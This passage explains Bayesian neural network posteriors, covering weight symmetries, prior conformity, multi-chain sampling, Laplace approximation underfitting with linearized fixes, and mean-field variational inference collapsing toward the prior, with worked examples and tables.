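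In a ReLU network, suppose unit A has incoming weights u and outgoing weight a, and the third unit is spare, with all its weights at zero. For any ρ between 0 and 1, we can split A across these two units by giving one the weights √(1−ρ)·(u, a) and the other √ρ·(u, a). They contribute fractions 1−ρ and ρ of A's output, so the function stays the same, as does the sum of squared weights. For example, a unit that computes 6x with both weights at 2.45 can become one unit that computes 2x with both weights at 1.41 and another that computes 4x with both at 2. The squared weights sum to 12 before and after the split.

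Raising ρ gradually from 0 to 1 moves A into the spare position. Three such moves swap A and B:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | spare |
| Move A from 1 to 3 | spare | B | A |
| Move B from 2 to 1 | B | spare | A |
| Move A from 3 to 2 | B | A | spare |

The likelihood and the Gaussian prior are both constant along the whole route, so no barrier separates the two copies.

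A sampler may still not find the route, because it is a thin curve in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Laurent and colleagues tracked the ranking of units by their largest weights during training. In ResNet18, the ranking changed a lot while the learning rate was high, but they saw no sign of swaps in the last phase of training.

### The prior favours balanced weights

Swaps leave a Gaussian prior with a single variance unchanged, but rescaling doesn't. Kobialka and colleagues work out the consequences in a linear network with M hidden units,

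f(x) = (w₁₁w₂₁ + w₁₂w₂₂ + … + w₁ₘw₂ₘ + … + w₁_M w₂_M)·x,

where w₁ₘ and w₂ₘ are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit m. The network can only represent straight lines through the origin. The data therefore determine just one quantity, the slope β in the brackets, however many units there are.

With one unit, β = w₁w₂. The inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means (AM-GM) gives

½(w₁² + w₂²) ≥ |w₁w₂| = |β|,

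with equality only if |w₁| = |w₂| = √|β|. The left side is the penalty from a Gaussian prior of variance 1, and the right side is fixed by the slope. Among all the weights that give the same slope, the prior therefore favours those of equal size, which Kobialka and colleagues call balancedness. For a slope of 6, the weights (2, 3) have 61% of the density of the balanced pair (2.45, 2.45), and (6, 1) have about 0.0004%. The infinitely long curve of equivalent weights becomes, in effect, a short one. In about two thirds of posterior draws with this slope, neither weight is more than 1.5 times the other.

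The MAP estimate must therefore be exactly balanced. Laurent and colleagues tested whether training produces balanced networks. They proved that every ReLU network, apart from degenerate cases, has exactly one rescaling with the smallest sum of squared weights, and they computed it for their 392-weight networks. Training with weight decay never reached this rescaling, so each trained network could be rescaled to compute the same function with a lower regularized loss, and was not quite a MAP estimate. The incomplete balancing also means that differences in scale contribute to the spread of weights across trained networks.

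### One slope shared by many units

With M units, adding up the inequality over the units gives

½ Σ(w₁ₘ² + w₂ₘ²) ≥ Σ|w₁ₘw₂ₘ| ≥ |β|.

The minimum is still |β|. The weights reach it when the incoming weights are √|β|·v, for any vector v of length one, and the outgoing weights are the same, with their signs flipped if β is negative. Each unit's incoming and outgoing weights must be equal in size, but the prior density is the same however the units divide the slope. With one unit, v can only be 1 or −1, so there are two isolated best settings. With two units, v can be any point on a circle, and with more, any point on a sphere, so the best settings form a connected set.

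The posterior covariance of a unit's two weights follows from symmetry and the constraint that the M products w₁ₘw₂ₘ add up to β. Flipping the signs of both weights changes neither the function nor the prior, so each weight has mean zero, and the covariance is the average of the product w₁ₘw₂ₘ. This average is the same for every unit because the units are interchangeable, so the covariance is β/M.

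Here are the exact values for a known slope of 2 and a prior variance of 1:

| Hidden units | Variance of each weight | Covariance of a unit's two weights | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.46 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With 100 units, the weights of any one unit look almost like draws from the prior, yet every draw of the whole network has a slope of exactly 2. (The variance approaches its prior value at a rate of 1/M, not 1/M² as Kobialka and colleagues state. For a slope of zero, it is exactly 1 − 1/M.)

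Kobialka and colleagues call this resemblance of the marginals to the prior "prior conformity". For general networks, they argue from a Gaussian approximation around a trained solution. In this approximation, the variance along the free directions equals the prior variance, as in the exact linear case. When most directions are free, each weight consists mostly of free components, so its marginal looks like the prior.

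### How copies divide a unit's work

ReLU networks with one hidden layer can be described in more detail. Suppose the interpolating network with the smallest sum of squared weights needs only M* units, while the actual network has more. Each unit of the actual network is then a scaled copy of one of the M* originals. Kobialka and colleagues fix which original each unit copies and study how the copies of one original split its contribution to the output. If copy m has √ρₘ times the original's weights, and the shares ρₘ add up to one, the function and the sum of squares stay the same, as they do along the route between swapped units.

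For two copies, the point (√ρ₁, √ρ₂) lies on a quarter of the unit circle, because its squared coordinates add up to one. The posterior density is constant on this arc, so arcs of equal length are equally probable. One copy's share exceeds 90% when the point lies within 18.4 degrees of either end, which has a probability of 41%. For k copies, the same argument on a sphere gives the symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter ½, a standard distribution over shares that add up to one. A parameter below one favours uneven shares.

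An actual posterior never lies exactly on this set, so Kobialka and colleagues also consider a thin shell around it. They obtain a Dirichlet distribution with parameter (p+1)/2, where p is the number of inputs. With five inputs and two copies, one copy would account for more than 90% of their combined output only 1.7% of the time. But their derivation needs the shell to be thicker around units with larger weights, while they define it as having constant thickness, which gives a parameter of ½ again. In a real posterior, the thickness depends on the data. The shell is thicker around a unit with small weights, because changing its incoming weights has less effect on the output. The symmetry between copies is therefore better supported than the value of the parameter.

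A typical share is 1/k, so the weights of each copy shrink as 1/√k, and the covariance between weights of different copies shrinks as 1/k². These rates rely on several assumptions:

- The network uses ReLU units and fits the data exactly.
- The smallest network that fits is unique up to reordering.
- The assignment of units to originals is fixed.
- The posterior has substantial mass close to the minimum-norm set.

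A single run of a sampler may well keep the same assignment, but the full posterior averages over all of them. The assumption about mass is harder to accept. In the linear network with 100 units and a slope of 2, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is 4, but the posterior average is 198. The density is highest on the minimum-norm set, but there is vastly more volume further away. A narrow prior or a small number of spare units would keep the posterior closer to the set. Otherwise, the weights shrink at the settings with the highest density, but typical draws are spread as widely as the prior.

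### Balance between layers

Kobialka and colleagues' result for deep ReLU networks without biases doesn't need the posterior to be near any particular set. Let layer l have the weight matrix W_l with d_l entries and prior variance τ_l². Then the posterior average of

‖W_l‖²/τ_l² − d_l

is the same for every layer. Without data this average is zero, since each squared weight then averages τ_l². The number thus measures how much the data have enlarged or shrunk a layer's weights as a whole.

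The proof compares the effects of rescaling different layers. Multiplying any one layer by 1.01 multiplies the output by 1.01, so it changes the likelihood by the same amount whichever layer we choose. Let R be the rate at which the negative log-likelihood rises under such a rescaling. Integrating by parts over the posterior (Stein's identity) shows that the posterior averages of R and ‖W_l‖²/τ_l² sum to d_l. Since R is the same for all layers, the difference above is too.

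When the sum of squared weights changes by the same amount in each layer, the change per weight is larger in small layers. Suppose the output layer has 16 weights, a middle layer has 256, and both have a prior variance of 1. If the average squared weight in the output layer rises from 1 to 1.5, the sum rises by 8. The same rise in the middle layer brings its average to only about 1.03. Middle layers should look more like the prior than small layers at the ends of the network.

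Kobialka and colleagues observed this pattern. The marginals of middle-layer weights closely matched the prior, while those in the first and last layers often had several peaks or were much narrower. They attribute the difference to biases, which shift the signal entering and leaving the network and break the exact balance. The unequal layer sizes may also contribute.

### Ten million samples

These experiments used far more samples than earlier work. The largest used 10 million samples from 10,000 chains, where a chain is one run of a sampler from its own starting point. Its network had four hidden layers of 16 units and modelled 1,503 airfoil measurements. The network had spare units, as Kobialka and colleagues' definition requires, but it did not have more weights than training outputs, with roughly 950 weights and 1,050 training examples. Other experiments used 8 million samples for a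 classification task with 351 examples, and a million each for a bike-sharing dataset and for a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

For comparison, they drew 8 million samples from a much smaller network with one hidden layer on the airfoil data. Plots of pairs of its weights showed distinct patterns from its symmetries. In the larger network, similar plots for the middle layers showed a single smooth bump close to the prior. On another dataset, they compared 20 chains in a small and a large network. Pooling the chains produced the smooth, prior-like shape only in the large network, although both networks predicted about equally well.

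The weights' marginals resembled the prior, but their joint posterior still reflected the data, which is not always true of variational posteriors in wide networks. On the airfoil data, the covariance matrices contained an intricate pattern of correlations, as the linear example would suggest.

Kobialka and colleagues also looked for redundancy directly in networks with one hidden layer. They grouped units with similar activations and searched for ways to shift outgoing weight within a group without changing the output much. Such shifts became more common in larger networks and were available at nearly every posterior sample. The flat directions are therefore present across the regions the sampler visited, not just at the trained solution where it started.

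Spare units can also make sampling easier. A ReLU unit has zero gradient when its input is negative, and a sampler can get stuck if this happens to all units at once. If the incoming weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability that all M units have zero gradient at a given positive network input is 2^(−M), which is one half for one unit and about one in a thousand for ten.

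### Does levelling off mean that the posterior was explored?

Kobialka and colleagues measured how predictions improved as they added chains. For each test input, they averaged the probability density of the correct output across samples and took the logarithm, then averaged these values over the test set. This score rose quickly, nearly levelled off after 10 to 20 chains, and kept rising slowly up to 10,000. They conclude that sampling an approximate posterior is feasible in practice, and that the smooth marginals suggest a connected surface.

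The levelling off is weaker evidence than it appears, because averages of independent runs generally level off. Suppose the density a chain assigns to a test output varies moderately from chain to chain, with relative variance s². With K chains, the expected logarithm of the average is below its limit by about s²/(2K). Ten chains then give about 90% of the possible gain over a single chain, and twenty give 95%, whatever distribution the chains come from. An average of separately trained networks, with no sampling, would level off too. With 1,000 members, such averages scored lower than the sampled ones on both Fashion-MNIST and the bike-sharing data, so we can't conclude from the levelling off that the limit is correct.

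The chains also started from trained networks. If they can't move between modes, each mode's share of the average depends on how often training finds it. For example, if two modes hold 90% and 10% of the posterior probability but training reaches each half the time, adding chains would bring the average closer to an equal mixture of the two. The score would then level off at the predictions of that mixture instead of the posterior's.

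Smooth marginals have a similar weakness. Each plot shows only two of about 950 weights, and thousands of separate clusters can overlap to form one smooth bump in such a view. Reordering makes this more likely, since different chains can place different roles at the same position. Fisher and Marzouk's results show that such clusters may make different predictions.

The layer balance theorem could serve as a further check on samplers for networks without biases. A sampler that stayed too close to its starting point would usually violate it. But well-separated modes each satisfy the theorem almost exactly on their own, so the check couldn't detect that a sampler had sampled them in the wrong proportions. The experiments support the more limited conclusion that a few dozen chains are enough for this type of sampler to give stable predictions.

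### Cheaper chains

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) introduced the approach of starting many short chains from trained networks. It used the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a particle moving over a landscape defined by the negative log-posterior. Each step needs a gradient over the whole dataset, and NUTS may take up to about a thousand steps per sample. In 2021, running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 took 512 of Google's TPU chips.

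*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) replaces NUTS with a sampler that moves the weights at constant speed and uses the gradient only to turn them. The sampler omits the usual step that accepts or rejects each move to correct for numerical error, and limits that error by keeping the step size small. Every chain takes exactly 60,000 steps. The first 50,000 tune the sampler and move the chain away from the trained weights, which sit at a density peak rather than where most of the probability lies. The linear network showed the same kind of gap, between 4 and 198.

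The new chains needed about a ninth as many gradient evaluations as NUTS. Sampling time fell from 48 minutes to 5 on the bike-sharing data and from 153 minutes to 20 on a larger protein dataset, but it didn't fall on the smallest dataset. Sommer and colleagues sampled networks with up to 106,190 weights. They deliberately spend little time on each mode and rely on the separately trained starting points to find different modes. This makes the method fast, but it means the optimizer determines each mode's share of the samples.

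Using small random batches of data further reduces the computation per step. Kobialka and colleagues used an established mini-batch version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample a ResNet with 76,106 weights on CIFAR-10. Training ten networks and sampling from them took 14.4 minutes, compared with 11.6 for training alone.

Random batches, however, add noise to the gradient. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* that this noise can change the distribution that the constant-speed sampler draws from. The sampler still targets the correct posterior in the limit of small steps if the noise is equally strong in every direction, but it generally targets a different distribution if the noise is uneven. On a curved test distribution in ten dimensions, the squared error of the second moments, relative to their natural variation,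 was 0.002 with even noise and 0.265 with correlated noise. Rescaling each weight by its estimated gradient noise reduced the error under correlated noise to 0.070, about the same as SGLD's 0.074.

Overparameterized networks are a difficult case for this remedy. As in linear regression, the data's gradients lie in the directions the data determine, so random batches add no noise along the free directions, and rescaling the weights one by one can't create any. Unless the sampler adds its own noise, only the prior's gradient and the sampler's momentum move the weights along the free directions.

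## Why does the Laplace approximation underfit, and why does linearizing the network help?

A Laplace approximation places a Gaussian around the weights of a trained network, which avoids running a sampler. David MacKay introduced the method to neural networks in the early 1990s. Networks with weights drawn from this Gaussian often fit the training data far worse than the trained network does. Surprisingly, the fit recovers if we predict with a cruder version of the network that is linear in its weights.

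### Building the Gaussian

The Laplace approximation starts with ordinary training, which gives the MAP estimate ŵ (or something close to it). Near ŵ, we approximate the negative log-posterior by a quadratic, which gives a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives.

With squared error and noise variance σ², the second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood are

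JᵀJ/σ² − Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, ŵ))·Qᵢ/σ²,

where Qᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the i-th training output with respect to the weights. The first term is the GGN matrix. The second is expensive to compute and can give the total negative eigenvalues, which would mean negative variances. Practitioners therefore drop it. Adding the prior precision α gives the usual Laplace covariance:

Σ = (GGN + αI)⁻¹.

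This is the exact posterior covariance of a linear model, with the network's Jacobian in place of the inputs, so every free direction again keeps the full prior variance of 1/α.

### Two ways to predict

Sampled Laplace draws weights from this Gaussian, runs the original network with each draw and averages the predictions. Linearized Laplace uses the same Gaussian but replaces the network with its first-order expansion around ŵ:

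f_lin(x, w) = f(x, ŵ) + J(x)(w − ŵ),

where J(x) holds the derivatives of the output at x. The expansion is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in x. In regression no sampling is needed, because the output is Gaussian with mean f(x, ŵ) and variance J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ.

*Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) traces the linearized Laplace approximation back to MacKay's work in 1992. It traces reports that sampled predictions perform poorly back to 2001. In 2019, Khan, Immer and colleagues revived linearization for regression in *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes*, and Foong and colleagues did the same. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer extended it to classification and other likelihoods in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020). Linearization is now the usual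 starting point for new work, such as *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026), though software such as *laplax* (2025) offers both linearized and sampled predictions.

The difference in test accuracy can be enormous:

| Network and data | Source | MAP estimate | Sampled Laplace | Linearized Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Roy and colleagues | 98.8% | 14.6% | 92.6% |
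| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | Roy and colleagues | 90.4% | 9.8% | 86.2% |
| Small ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Roy and colleagues | 91.3% | 71.7% | 86.3% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | Immer and colleagues | 91.4% | 84.4% | 92.3% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Immer and colleagues | 80.9% | 21.7% | 81.4% |

The LeNet here is a small convolutional network with about 44,000 weights, and the ResNet has about 270,000. All the datasets have ten classes, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy. On MNIST, the sampled version had an average negative log-likelihood of 3.81, which is worse than the 2.30 from giving every class a probability of 10%.

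Linearized Laplace performed worse than the MAP estimate in the experiments by Roy and colleagues but slightly better in those by Immer and colleagues. Tuning may explain some of the difference. Roy and colleagues chose the prior precision that suited sampled Laplace best and used it for both methods, whereas Immer and colleagues tuned it separately for each. Even with separate tuning, linearized Laplace did not always match the MAP estimate. On a small dataset of handwritten digits, its negative log-likelihood was 0.250, compared with 0.094 for the MAP estimate and 0.875 for sampled Laplace.

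### Straight directions and curved sets

Approximating the posterior with a Gaussian introduces one error, and linearizing the network introduces another. Roy and colleagues explain why the two errors largely cancel at the training inputs, though we would expect them to add up.

The Gaussian has the full prior variance along the free directions at ŵ, which are straight lines. But the weights that give equal predictions generally lie on curves, such as the hyperbola of the single unit w₁·ReLU(w₂x). If the prior variance is 1, a step of two standard deviations along the free direction at (2.45, 2.45) changes the unit's output from 6x to 4x. The exact posterior would follow the hyperbola. In the linearized network, the weights that give equal predictions lie on the same straight lines along which the Gaussian is wide, so moving along them leaves the predictions unchanged.

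One unit loses only part of its output this way, but the losses build up with width. Take a linear network with M hidden units and evaluate it at x = 1, so that its output is

f = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_M v_M,

with incoming weights uₘ and outgoing weights vₘ. Every weight has prior variance τ², and we observe f = 2 without noise. The MAP estimate is balanced, with uₘ = vₘ for every unit and squares that add up to 2 in each layer.

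Now change the weights by aₘ and bₘ. The output changes by

Σ uₘ(aₘ + bₘ) + Σ aₘbₘ.

The first sum is the first-order change, which is zero in the free directions. There are 2M − 1 of these. What remains is Σ aₘbₘ, or ½δᵀQδ if δ is the whole step and Q is the matrix of second derivatives of f. We can write it as

aₘbₘ = ¼(aₘ + bₘ)² − ¼(aₘ − bₘ)².

So the output rises if a unit's two weights move together and falls if they move apart. Q has M eigenvalues of +1 for moving together and M of −1 for moving apart. The observation determines one direction of the first kind, which leaves M − 1 free directions that raise the output and M that lower it. A random step with variance τ² along any one of them changes the output by τ²/2 on average, up or down, with a variance of τ⁴/2. Adding these up, the output of sampled Laplace has

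mean 2 − τ²/2 and variance (M − ½)τ⁴.

Before we observed anything, the variance was Mτ⁴. With τ² = 1/√M, which keeps that prior variance at 1 for every width, the predictions at the training input are:

| Hidden units | Mean, sampled | Variance, sampled | Mean, linearized | Variance, linearized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 0.95 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.95 | 0.995 | 2 | 0 |
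| 10,000 | 1.995 | 0.99995 | 2 | 0 |

The exact posterior also has mean 2 and variance 0, since we observed the output without noise. Sampled Laplace has the right mean, but its variance for the training output is almost as large as the prior variance. With 10,000 units, a typical step along one free direction changes the output by only about 0.005, but steps along all 19,999 such directions together produce this variance.

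*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) instead describes underfitting as a degraded mean prediction, which the network's nonlinearity moves away from the MAP prediction. In this example the mean barely moves. But in classification, spread in the scores also changes the average probability. In a two-class problem where a score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, a score with mean 2 and variance 1 gives an average probability of about 0.84.

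Linearized Laplace can't underfit the training data in this way. Its variance, summed over the training outputs, is σ² times the effective dimension, which is never more than the number of training outputs. The average variance per training output is therefore at most σ², the noise variance, however many weights the network has.

### What linearizing loses

A good fit at the training inputs doesn't guarantee the right uncertainty elsewhere. We can check this by giving the linear network a second input with its own incoming weights. The single observation is still an output of 2, now at the input (1, 0), and we ask about (0, 1), where the data say nothing about the sign of the output. With 100 hidden units and τ² = 0.1:

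| | Mean at (1, 0) | Variance at (1, 0) | Variance at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact posterior | 2 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Sampled Laplace | 1.95 | 0.995 | 1.2 |
| Linearized Laplace | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Linearized Laplace is exactly right at the training input but gives only a fifth of the exact posterior's uncertainty at the new input, (0, 1). The output there depends on the second set of incoming weights multiplied by the outgoing weights. Linearizing holds the outgoing weights at their MAP values, whose squares sum to 2. In the exact posterior, that sum averages about 10.3, because typical draws are much larger than the MAP estimate. The gap would be smaller in a network trained with little weight decay, since its weights would stay larger.

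The linearized variance also depends on which of the equivalent weight settings training finds, because rescaling a ReLU unit changes the GGN matrix but not the function. Roy and colleagues therefore call linearized Laplace only "infinitesimally" invariant. They propose Laplace diffusion, which uses the original network and makes the samples follow the curved sets.

### Testing the explanation

If free directions cause the underfitting, a GGN matrix of higher rank should reduce it. Roy and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and kept its weights fixed while they computed the GGN matrix from subsets of the training images of different sizes. Larger subsets gave the matrix a higher rank and left fewer free directions. The training accuracy of sampled Laplace rose with the rank.

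The explanation predicts this, but adding images changes more than the rank. It also raises the eigenvalues of directions that the data had already determined. For example, counting every image twice would double every eigenvalue and narrow the Gaussian without removing any free directions.

In a smaller experiment, Roy and colleagues fitted a network with two hidden layers of ten units to a sine curve and split each draw from the Gaussian into its free and determined components. Running the original network with only the free component produced large uncertainty at the training inputs. A small classifier gave the same result.

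The theory applies less obviously to the networks in their main benchmark, because neither the LeNet nor the ResNet has more weights than training outputs (600,000 for MNIST and 500,000 for CIFAR-10). But most of the eigenvalues are small, and directions with eigenvalues far below α are nearly free. The computation also treats many directions as exactly free, since it used at most 2,000 leading eigenvectors for the LeNet and 5,000 for the ResNet, and gave every other direction the full prior variance.

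A small example suggests that sampled Laplace can also underfit in models that aren't overparameterized, although Roy and colleagues write that underfitting has only been observed in overparameterized ones. Immer and colleagues classified points on a line with the function 5·tanh(wx + b), which has two weights. A long sampling run showed that the exact posterior is skewed and allows only positive slopes w. The Laplace approximation's Gaussian is symmetric, so it also covers negative slopes, which reverse the two classes. Linearizing the function fixed the predictions here too.

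Linearizing would not have helped in the other example, where Bergamin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with two weights to classes that a straight line can separate. A logistic regression's score is already linear in its weights, so linearizing changes nothing. The Gaussian again covered weights that the exact posterior practically rules out, and a draw from that region classified badly. Free directions can explain why large networks underfit so severely, but a Gaussian can also have the wrong shape without them.

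### The consistency argument

Immer and colleagues had earlier justified linearization without referring to free directions. Their argument starts from the term the GGN matrix leaves out, which multiplies the prediction errors by the network's second derivatives. This term is zero if the network fits every example perfectly, which they consider unrealistic and undesirable, or if the network is linear in its weights. Using the GGN matrix therefore amounts to replacing the network with its linear expansion. The Gaussian is an approximate posterior for that linear model, so we should also use the linear model to predict.

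By this reasoning, the Laplace approximation underfits because it combines a posterior for the linearized network with predictions from the original network. It also follows that linearized Laplace isn't really an additional approximation, since we already linearized the network when we computed the covariance.

The argument shows which model to pair with the Gaussian, but not how much error a mismatch will cause. It also relies too heavily on the network fitting the data imperfectly. In the example with M hidden units, the network fits the observation exactly, so the omitted term is zero and the GGN matrix gives the true curvature at the MAP estimate. Sampled Laplace still loses almost everything the network learned, because the Gaussian extends too far beyond the region where a quadratic describes the posterior. Roy and colleagues identify the directions in which this happens.

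*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) combines the two accounts. A Gaussian matches the straight sets of the linearized network, and a suitably curved distribution matches the curved sets of the original network. Sampled Laplace, which pairs a Gaussian with the curved sets, is the only one of the three combinations that underfits.

### Narrowing the Gaussian

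A simpler way to make sampled Laplace usable is to keep the original network and raise the prior precision α until the samples stay close to the MAP estimate. Bergamin and colleagues note that tuning α after training is common and often crucial, though it has no theoretical justification. Roy and colleagues needed a large α to get meaningful samples for CIFAR-10, which is why accuracy there fell only to 71.7%.

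Raising α also shrinks the uncertainty we wanted from the posterior. In the network with two inputs and 100 hidden units, multiplying α by ten cuts the variance of sampled Laplace at the training input from 0.995 to 0.01, which might be acceptable. But it also cuts the variance at (0, 1) from 1.2 to 0.03, whereas the exact posterior under the original prior has a variance of 1.03 there. Roy and colleagues similarly report that a high prior precision shrinks the predictive uncertainty almost to zero.

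In 2018, Ritter and colleagues narrowed the Gaussian with damping, a technique from optimization that adds a constant to the curvature. In the comparison by Immer and colleagues, damping raised the accuracy of sampled Laplace on CIFAR-10 from 21.7% to 80.8%, almost level with the MAP estimate. They also tested whether uncertainty could separate the CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers, scoring each method by the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. The damped version scored 0.783, the MAP estimate 0.792 and linearized Laplace 0.843, so the narrowed posterior was no better at this than the MAP estimate alone. Damping did better with a network trained on Fashion-MNIST and shown handwritten digits, where it scored 0.947, compared with 0.864 for the MAP estimate and 0.955 for linearized Laplace.

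*Bayes without Underfitting*, by Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), instead removes the component of each sample that the training data determine, so the Gaussian varies only in directions the data don't constrain.

### Approximating the covariance

This all assumes we can use the full covariance. For the ResNet with 272,378 weights, the covariance has about 74 billion entries and would take up about 300 gigabytes. Inverting it directly takes time proportional to D³, or to (NO)³ if we work with the training outputs instead.

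*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (Antorán Cabiscol, 2024) avoids the inversion by using stochastic gradient descent to draw samples from the linearized model's posterior. This made it possible to apply linearized Laplace to a network with 25 million weights trained on ImageNet, without assuming that any weights are independent. Most users instead simplify the covariance, often with a Kronecker-factored approximation, which keeps correlations within each layer in compressed form and ignores those between layers. Immer and colleagues used this approximation for their image networks.

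Another option is to treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, calls last-layer versions the most practical form of the Laplace approximation. A network's output is linear in its last-layer weights, so the sampled and linearized predictions are identical and the problem with curved sets does not arise. In the tests by Roy and colleagues, a last-layer approximation reached 98.7% on MNIST and 89.9% on CIFAR-10, close to the MAP estimate. However, it leaves out uncertainty about the hidden features.

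A diagonal approximation keeps all the weights but treats them as independent. It reached 97.6% on MNIST, far above sampled Laplace with the full GGN matrix. However, Roy and colleagues tuned its prior precision separately and found that it needed a high value, which often made the approximation almost deterministic. They therefore left it out of the CIFAR-10 results.

They also observed that linearizing helps a diagonal approximation much less. Steps along the free directions don't affect a linearized network, but a Gaussian with independent weights can't put its variance mainly in those directions, because they usually involve many weights. On all eight small datasets that Immer and colleagues tested, linearized Laplace had a worse negative log-likelihood with a diagonal covariance than with a full one.

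The model y = (w₁ + … + wₙ)/√n shows how much information a diagonal approximation can lose. With the full covariance and noise of variance 0.01, one observation reduces the variance of the output from 1 to 0.0099. The diagonal of the GGN matrix splits the observation's precision of 100 into n entries of 100/n. With 10,000 weights, each entry adds only 0.01 to a prior precision of 1, and the output variance falls only to 0.99. Linearizing the model cannot correct this error because the model is already linear.

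## Why does mean-field variational inference ignore the data in wide networks?

Diagonal Laplace approximations and mean-field variational inference both treat the weights as independent. The Laplace approximation takes each variance from the curvature at a single point, while mean-field variational inference chooses all the means and variances together by maximizing one objective. Choosing them together doesn't recover the information lost by assuming independence. In a linear model, the two methods give exactly the same variances, and in some wide networks mean-field variational inference also gets the mean prediction wrong.

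### Expected fit minus divergence

Let q be the approximate distribution over the weights and p the prior. Variational inference maximizes

E_q[log p(data | w)] − KL(q‖p),

known as the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The first term is the expected fit, which is the log-likelihood averaged over draws from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the prior. The ELBO falls short of log p(data) by exactly the divergence of q from the exact posterior, so maximizing it brings q as close to the posterior as the chosen family allows.

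When the weights are independent Gaussians, the divergence from the prior is a sum over weights. If a weight's mean is m prior standard deviations from zero and its variance is a fraction s of its prior variance, it contributes

½(m² + s − 1 − ln s).

Halving a variance costs about 0.1, and cutting it to a ten-thousandth costs 4.1.

### An average of K weights

In *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022) work through a linear model whose output is the average of K weights plus noise. Each weight has prior variance K, so the average has prior variance 1 for every K. If the noise variance σ² is 0.1 and we observe one output y, the exact posterior variance of the average is 1/(1 + 10) = 0.091, whatever K is.

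For the mean-field solution, all the weights play the same role, so they share one mean m and one fraction s. The average then has mean m and variance s. Leaving out constants, the ELBO is

−(1/2σ²)·[(y − m)² + s] − ½m² − (K/2)(s − 1 − ln s).

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

m = y/(1 + σ²), s = Kσ²/(Kσ² + 1).

| Number of weights K | Mean, exact and mean-field | Variance, exact | Variance, mean-field |
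|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91y | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0.91y | 0.091 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.91y | 0.091 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.91y | 0.091 | 0.99 |

The mean-field prediction is correct on average, but with many weights its variance is almost what it was before we saw any data.

The optimal parameters given by Kurle and colleagues contradict this. They write q as the prior multiplied by a Gaussian factor for each weight, and centre that factor on y for every K. With their variance for the factor, this centre would put the mean of the average at y/(1 + Kσ²), which falls from 0.91y at K = 1 to 0.0099y at K = 1,000. Their variance is right, but the centre should be y(1 + Kσ²)/(1 + σ²). When the exact posterior is Gaussian, the best mean-field Gaussian always has the same mean as that posterior.

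### Paying for the free directions

The observation constrains one direction in weight space, the average of the weights, and leaves the other K − 1 free. Independent weights with equal variances have the same variance in every direction, so the mean-field approximation can narrow the average only by narrowing every other direction too. Reducing the variance of the average to 0.091 of its prior value requires the same reduction for every weight, and each weight then adds 0.74 to the KL divergence from the prior. With 1,000 weights the total is 744, while the expected log-likelihood improves by only 4.5. The exact posterior narrows only the constrained direction, which adds 0.74 in total.

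Kurle and colleagues measure this cost by constructing a second distribution, which averages the same Gaussian factors over all shifts of the weights that leave their sum unchanged. It fits the observation equally well but keeps the prior variance along the free directions. Its ELBO is higher by

(K − 1)/2 · (s − 1 − ln s),

which they call the invariance gap. This is the divergence charged for the K − 1 free directions.

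| Number of weights K | Gap if the variance is correct (s = 0.091) | Gap at the mean-field optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 74 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 744 | 0.025 |

The gap vanishes when q equals the prior. As K grows, the optimum therefore moves back towards the prior.

Kurle and colleagues conclude that the mean-field distribution with s = 0.091 would be sufficient for prediction, if only we could optimize the corrected objective. That holds at the training input but not elsewhere. Consider a second output, formed by adding half the weights, subtracting the other half and dividing by K. The observation says nothing about it. With 1,000 weights, the variances are:

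| | Observed output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.091 | 1 |
| Best mean-field distribution | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mean-field distribution with s = 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |

A single fraction s can't be right for both outputs. Counting the observation K times also gives the variances in the last row. This is an extreme case of the "cold posteriors" that practitioners use. But these shifts are not strictly symmetries, because they change predictions at other inputs.

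### When the mean reverts too

Coker and colleagues proved a stronger result for fully connected neural networks of any fixed depth. They assume standard Gaussian priors on the weights, Gaussian observation noise, and that each layer's output is divided by the square root of its width. The activation must have a bounded slope and be odd, meaning that φ(−z) = −φ(z), as with tanh. For any fixed dataset, as the width grows, the predictive distribution of the best mean-field approximation converges to that of the prior, except that an output bias can still fit the overall level of the data. The exact predictive distribution still fits the data in this limit.

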